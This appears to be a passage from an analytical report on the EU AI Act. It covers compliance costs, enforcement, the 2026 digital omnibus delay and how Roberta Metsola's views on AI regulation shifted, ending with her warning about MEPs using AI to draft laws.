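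For this start-up, €300,000 would be 15% of turnover. The actual cost is probably lower, because a hiring tool needs no outside certification. Even so, the €100,000 for staff would exceed the firm's maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules, which is 3% of turnover, or €60,000. Fear of a fine is therefore a weak reason for a firm this small to comply. A stronger reason is that authorities can take an unlawful product off the market and careful customers will look for the CE mark. These figures are estimates, since the high-risk duties do not apply yet. They will not cover a tool already on sale when they start unless its maker substantially modifies it, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

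Bias testing comes close to serving both aims, because a tool that overlooks good candidates for irrelevant reasons is also a worse product. The documentation and registration are mostly a burden on the start-up, and they benefit applicants and regulators.

### Objections from both sides

Human rights groups thought the law too weak. Mher Hakobyan of Amnesty International said the EU had put industry and law enforcement agencies ahead of people. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now criticised exemptions for police and migration authorities and "prohibitions so full of loopholes" that some of the most dangerous uses remained legal, according to IAPP. The Left group in the Parliament accused the member states of "rolling out the red carpet for Big Tech", according to Brussels Signal's *‘Digital enforcer’ Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act*.

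The Act's text supports much of what they said about the police and migration authorities. Emotion recognition is legal at borders. The ban on predicting who will commit a crime covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits, so a police force can avoid it by adding other information. The charge that the law favours industry is harder to sustain, given what the law requires of the start-up described above. The best evidence for the charge is Article 6, which lets companies judge for themselves whether their product is exempt from the high-risk list. ECNL had warned about that loophole in 2023. But a company that claims an exemption must document its reasons and register the system.

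On the innovation side, Italy's Five Star Movement, the only large Italian party that did not vote in favour, warned of "entry barriers" and of discouraging European innovation, ANSA reported. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, asked for support for innovative companies and easier access to capital. The AI Act provides no capital, and a regulation of this kind could hardly do so. There is more support for the warning about barriers. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission itself later argued that without changes the costs could fall disproportionately on smaller firms, and it wanted to avoid a market in which only large companies could compete. The German AI Association called the Commission's proposed relief "meaningful steps" (KIBV, 2026).

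Breton said the EU was regulating "as little as possible – but as much as needed". Benifei said the final text reflected the Parliament's priorities "a great deal", which in his experience was rare. He had a good case, since the European Parliamentary Research Service credits MEPs with a longer list of bans, the rights to complain and to an explanation, and the assessment of effects on fundamental rights. But it describes the assessment as a requirement for high-risk systems in general before they reach the market, when the duty binds only some of the organisations that use them. The Parliament won new rights on most of the subjects it cared about but gave up much of their scope, especially where the police were concerned.

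Criticism from both sides, which politicians sometimes take as a sign that they have found the right balance, is poor evidence of it here because the two sides were criticising different provisions. The law could be too lenient on police cameras and too strict on small software firms at the same time.

### Enforcement of the bans

A ban works as a limit only if somebody enforces it. The first eight bans applied from February 2025, but the AI Office and the national authorities began enforcing them only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission. Member states had to name their authorities by August 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing by the Parliament's research service, found that the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 countries by March 2026. Some of the others may have chosen an authority without yet appearing on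 the list. *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that officials worried about limited capacity and inconsistent approaches, and saw no quick solution.

The AI Office is better equipped on paper. It can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect, she reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A panel of 60 independent experts advises it, and the public and company insiders can report suspected breaches online.

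However, national authorities are mainly responsible for supervising police use of facial recognition. The protection that MEPs fought over hardest therefore depends on supervisors appointed by the same governments that run the police. If a country names no supervisor, the European Commission may open infringement proceedings, according to the Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*.

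## What Metsola has said about regulating AI since the vote

On 31 October 2024, before any of the AI Act's duties applied, Metsola told a banking conference in Madrid that the "jury's still out on whether we found this balance" in regulating AI. Schickler reported the remark for Euronews in *‘Era of government stability is over,’ says EU Parliament President*.

Metsola was speaking in a moderated discussion with Ana Botín, Santander's executive chair. The agenda, Santander's *International Banking Conference 2024* (2024), lists the journalist James Harding as moderator. They discussed two recent reports on the EU economy, by the former Italian prime ministers Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta, and singled out the advice to avoid over-regulation and cut red tape, according to Santander's *Growth and Competitiveness in Europe*. Botín had opened the conference by warning, in the words of Santander's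 summary, that regulators must strike a careful balance or risk stifling growth. Euronews does not quote what Metsola's "this balance" refers to, but she may have been picking up Botín's phrase.

### The argument in Madrid

Put in order, and with the unstated steps written in, her remarks make this argument:

1. A good AI law balances regulation with innovation.
2. AI is still growing and will take over much of people's lives, so it is doubtful whether a law can regulate it.
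3. If the law stifles innovation and creativity, Europe has only restricted itself by legislating first.
4. Nobody yet knows whether it will.
5. So it is an open question whether the AI Act found the balance.

The third step is conditional, so Metsola did not say that the law was stifling anything. Schickler goes a little further than her quoted words when he writes that she suggested Brussels might have got the law wrong.

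The second step is the weakest, because it would count against any AI law, however well balanced. A technology that is still changing can be regulated if the law can change too. The AI Act partly allows for this, since the Commission may amend the list of high-risk uses without a new law.

| Subject | March 2024 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Being first | A reason for pride | Of no use if the law stifles innovation |
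| Innovation | The law "means" innovation and will allow Europeans to lead | The law might hold innovation back |
| The spread of AI | AI is part of daily life, and now of legislation too | AI will take over much of life, but can it be regulated? |
| Fundamental rights | "Equally" important | Absent from her reported remarks |

Both times, Metsola started from the fact that AI is becoming part of everyday life. In March she treated this as a reason for a law, and in October as a reason to doubt whether a law could work. The remarks Euronews quoted don't mention rights, which may only reflect its choice of quotes, but in them she worried about the balance between regulation and innovation.

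### A change of mind, or the same standard?

Metsola may have changed her mind as the politics changed, which would explain why she first predicted that the law would help innovation and later worried that it would hinder it. The European elections of June 2024 strengthened the extremes, and Draghi's report in September put Europe's weak competitiveness at the top of the agenda. In Madrid, she also wanted the EU to "stop and take stock" before passing more laws.

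However, Metsola had some of her doubts about regulation before the elections. Eight days after the vote, she told EU leaders that bureaucracy had pushed people away. Her office also still took a favourable view of the Act that autumn. The European Parliament's *Harnessing Science, Technology, and Innovation for a Peaceful and Sustainable Future* (2024), a draft speech her staff wrote for a vice-president, Nicolae Ştefănuţă, to give on her behalf in Geneva on 16 October, describes the AI Act as a law "that strikes the right balance between innovation and safety". That date was more than a month after Draghi's report and 15 days before Madrid. A draft for a colleague is weak evidence of what Metsola herself believed, but it makes a settled change of mind over the summer less likely.

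The other explanation is that she was holding an untested law to the standard she had always applied. It is sensible to say "the jury's still out" on a law before its duties begin. She had applied the same standard a few weeks earlier, without criticising the AI Act, in *Roberta Metsola en la clausura del Campus FAES 2024* (2024), a speech to a Spanish conservative foundation in which she said she wanted a Union "agile enough to find a balance between innovation and regulation".

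If Metsola was only waiting for results in October, she should have been waiting for them in March too, when there was just as little evidence. Instead, she predicted that the law would allow Europeans to become world leaders. Waiting for results also doesn't explain why she asked whether AI could be regulated at all, since that is a doubt about the whole project and has nothing to do with timing.

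Metsola's office told parliamentarians in Geneva that the law had the right balance, but she told bankers in Madrid that this was still undecided. The difference in audience probably explains much of the contrast. Her confidence in the law fell between March and October, at least in front of some audiences, but there is no good evidence that she had come to oppose it.

### Simplification in 2025

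In 2025 Metsola argued for simpler EU law in general, without mentioning the AI Act. In May she called for less regulation, more innovation and drastic cuts to bureaucracy, according to the European Parliament's *Metsola calls to “re-launch Europe as a global power”*. She wanted engineers and coders to have the space "to compete, to innovate and to lead".

She was more self-critical that August in *Europe is only what we make of it*, a speech at the Rimini Meeting, a large annual gathering in Italy. Metsola said the EU had to be honest about where it had gone "too far, too fast" and where it had perhaps not gone far enough. She contrasted 13,000 pieces of EU legislation in the previous parliamentary term with 3,000 in the United States. As examples of laws that the Parliament had softened or delayed, she cited ones on packaging, corporate reporting, supply chains and import tariffs. In October,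 at a leaders' meeting in Copenhagen, she again listed simplification measures, none of them on AI, according to the European Parliament's *Metsola to EU leaders*.

By then, others were asking for the AI Act to be treated the same way. In July 2025 the heads of 40 European technology companies, including ASML, Siemens and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause, and in September Draghi called for a delay to the Act's last phase, according to PYMNTS, a financial news site. The Commission resisted at first, and one of its officials said in September that its planned package would not completely overhaul the Act, Euronews reported.

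### The digital omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws, with a separate regulation for the AI Act. France and Germany backed the plan to ease the rules, according to Euronews. The most important change to the AI Act was to delay the duties for high-risk systems.

Metsola has mentioned simplifying the AI rules at least twice. According to the business news site MaltaCEOs, she told EU leaders on 19 March 2026 that the Parliament would soon settle its position on this. *Metsola to leaders* (Bonini, 2026) quotes her as saying in the same speech that simplification deserved "every possible effort". She also said that Europe had to be ready to take risks. She was proposing a European agency to finance high-risk projects when she said this, so she was not asking anyone to accept more of the risks that the AI Act covers.

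A week later, on 26 March, MEPs adopted their negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Parliament and Council negotiators reached a deal early on 7 May. The two committees responsible approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026).

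The full Parliament adopted the law on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council approved it the same month. Abstentions had risen more than sevenfold since March. The amended Act received 100 fewer votes in favour than the original did in March 2024. As in 2024, Parliament's resolution formally tasked Metsola with forwarding the text to the other institutions.

In *Metsola to EU leaders*, her speech to the European Council that June, she listed the agreement on AI first among the Parliament's achievements on competitiveness. She did not discuss its content or say whether it restored the balance she had doubted in Madrid. But her presenting a revision of the Act as an achievement is some evidence that she did not think the Act already had the right balance.

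The law changes more than the dates, according to the European Parliament's summary of the adopted text:

- An AI component counts as a "safety component" only if it is likely to harm the health and safety of people or property. A function that merely assists the user or improves performance no longer brings high-risk duties automatically.
- Machinery with AI in it has to meet only the safety rules for machinery, which must give equivalent protection.
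- Companies that have outgrown small-firm status get some of the exemptions that small firms have.
- Developers may process personal data to find and correct bias in any AI system, not just high-risk ones, if this is strictly necessary.
- Each country must have a regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original Act required.
- The AI Office gains sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

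The law also adds the ninth ban, on non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material. The ban followed a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

### What applies in December 2026

| Duties | Apply from |
|---|---|
| First eight bans | February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission from August 2026 |
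| Transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes | August 2026 |
| Ninth ban | December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The Act's bans, its duties for general-purpose models and its transparency duties apply now. The European Commission lists all nine bans on its page about the Act. The duties for high-risk systems, which are the largest part of the law, do not apply yet. Without the omnibus, they would have started on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for systems built into products.

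### The case for and against the omnibus

Supporters of the delay have a strong practical argument. Companies need technical standards that explain how to meet the high-risk duties, and these were not ready. If the old date had stood, a firm selling a hiring tool would have had to guess what counts as sufficiently representative data, then perhaps redo the work when the standards arrived.

The broader argument is about competitiveness. *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*, published by ERT, a lobby group for large European companies, cites an estimate that complying with regulation may cost about €500 billion a year. That figure covers regulation in general, so it does not show what the AI Act costs or what the omnibus saves. Von der Leyen argued that the deal provided both an "innovation-friendly environment" and stronger protection for citizens, according to 150sec, a site that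 covers start-ups.

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, said the proposal was "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech", Euronews reported. Members of the Parliament's civil liberties committee called it a "deregulation initiative", according to heise online's *Digital “Omnibus”*. At a hearing on 26 January 2026, MEPs questioned whether the changes would bring legal certainty and how much American technology companies had influenced them, according to Andrews's *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*.

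BEUC's charge is overstated for the AI part. The omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which fall mainly on the big American developers, and it gave the AI Office more power over them. The amended Act also keeps the old computing threshold for "systemic risk", although an industry group had complained that the proposal did not raise it, according to the same Euronews report. Much of the relief goes to makers of high-risk systems and to mid-sized firms, many of them European.

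The objection about legal certainty is stronger. Metsola herself told the leaders in March that business wanted a "predictable, clear and reliable framework". MEPs then changed a deadline less than seven weeks before it fell, and companies that had prepared on time gained nothing from the change.

The delay also harms the people these systems assess. Job applicants must wait 16 months longer for the required bias checks and human oversight. Tools already on sale when the duties start are mostly exempt, so the delay will also exempt most products released in those 16 months. Better standards may justify the delay, but only if they are ready by December 2027.

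### Rimini and the warning to MEPs

Metsola spoke directly about AI when she returned to Rimini on 26 August 2026. In *Europe represents an opportunity for our children* (2026), she said that Europe would not be "a mere spectator" in the global race for AI and that its perspective was "neither American nor Chinese". She said Europe should shape the future so that technology always serves humanity. Euractiv's *Metsola begrüßt Melonis „gesunden Menschenverstand“* reported the speech mainly as a call for competitiveness and deregulation, which accurately describes most of it.

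She did not mention the AI Act or its new dates, but she did criticise the EU's packaging rules as an example of a law that hurt small firms, calling them "rigid and counterproductive". As in March 2024, she spoke of Europe leading on AI in its own way and of people coming first, but this time she did not claim that a law would bring this about.

At an event in the Parliament on 4 November 2026, Metsola told MEPs that drafting an amendment with AI could not replace a real debate with colleagues, and that AI legal research could not replace judgement on hard decisions. She said that elected members remained responsible for every decision and that the public should know when they had used AI. *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws* (Kitson, 2026) both paraphrase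 her remarks, relying on a report by Politico. Kitson adds that she accepted the use of AI to help draft amendments.

Officials had already seen a sharp rise in amendments written with AI, some of which cited laws that do not exist. Alessandro Chiocchetti, the Parliament's secretary-general, described a case in which an AI tool misinformed a member about the law. It took the institution's legal staff two days to show that the tool was wrong. Since 2024, staff have had to label work done with AI, but MEPs have no such duty. The administration is preparing guidelines on disclosure, confidential files and checking, and the Parliament may have to change its rules of procedure to bind MEPs.

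This warning, though not about the AI Act, helps clarify Metsola's doubts in Madrid. She asked there whether a growing technology could be regulated, yet two years later she wanted openness about AI and human responsibility for decisions in her own institution. The Act's rules on transparency and human oversight rest on similar ideas. Her doubts seem to have been much more about the burden on companies than about whether people should set limits on how they use AI.
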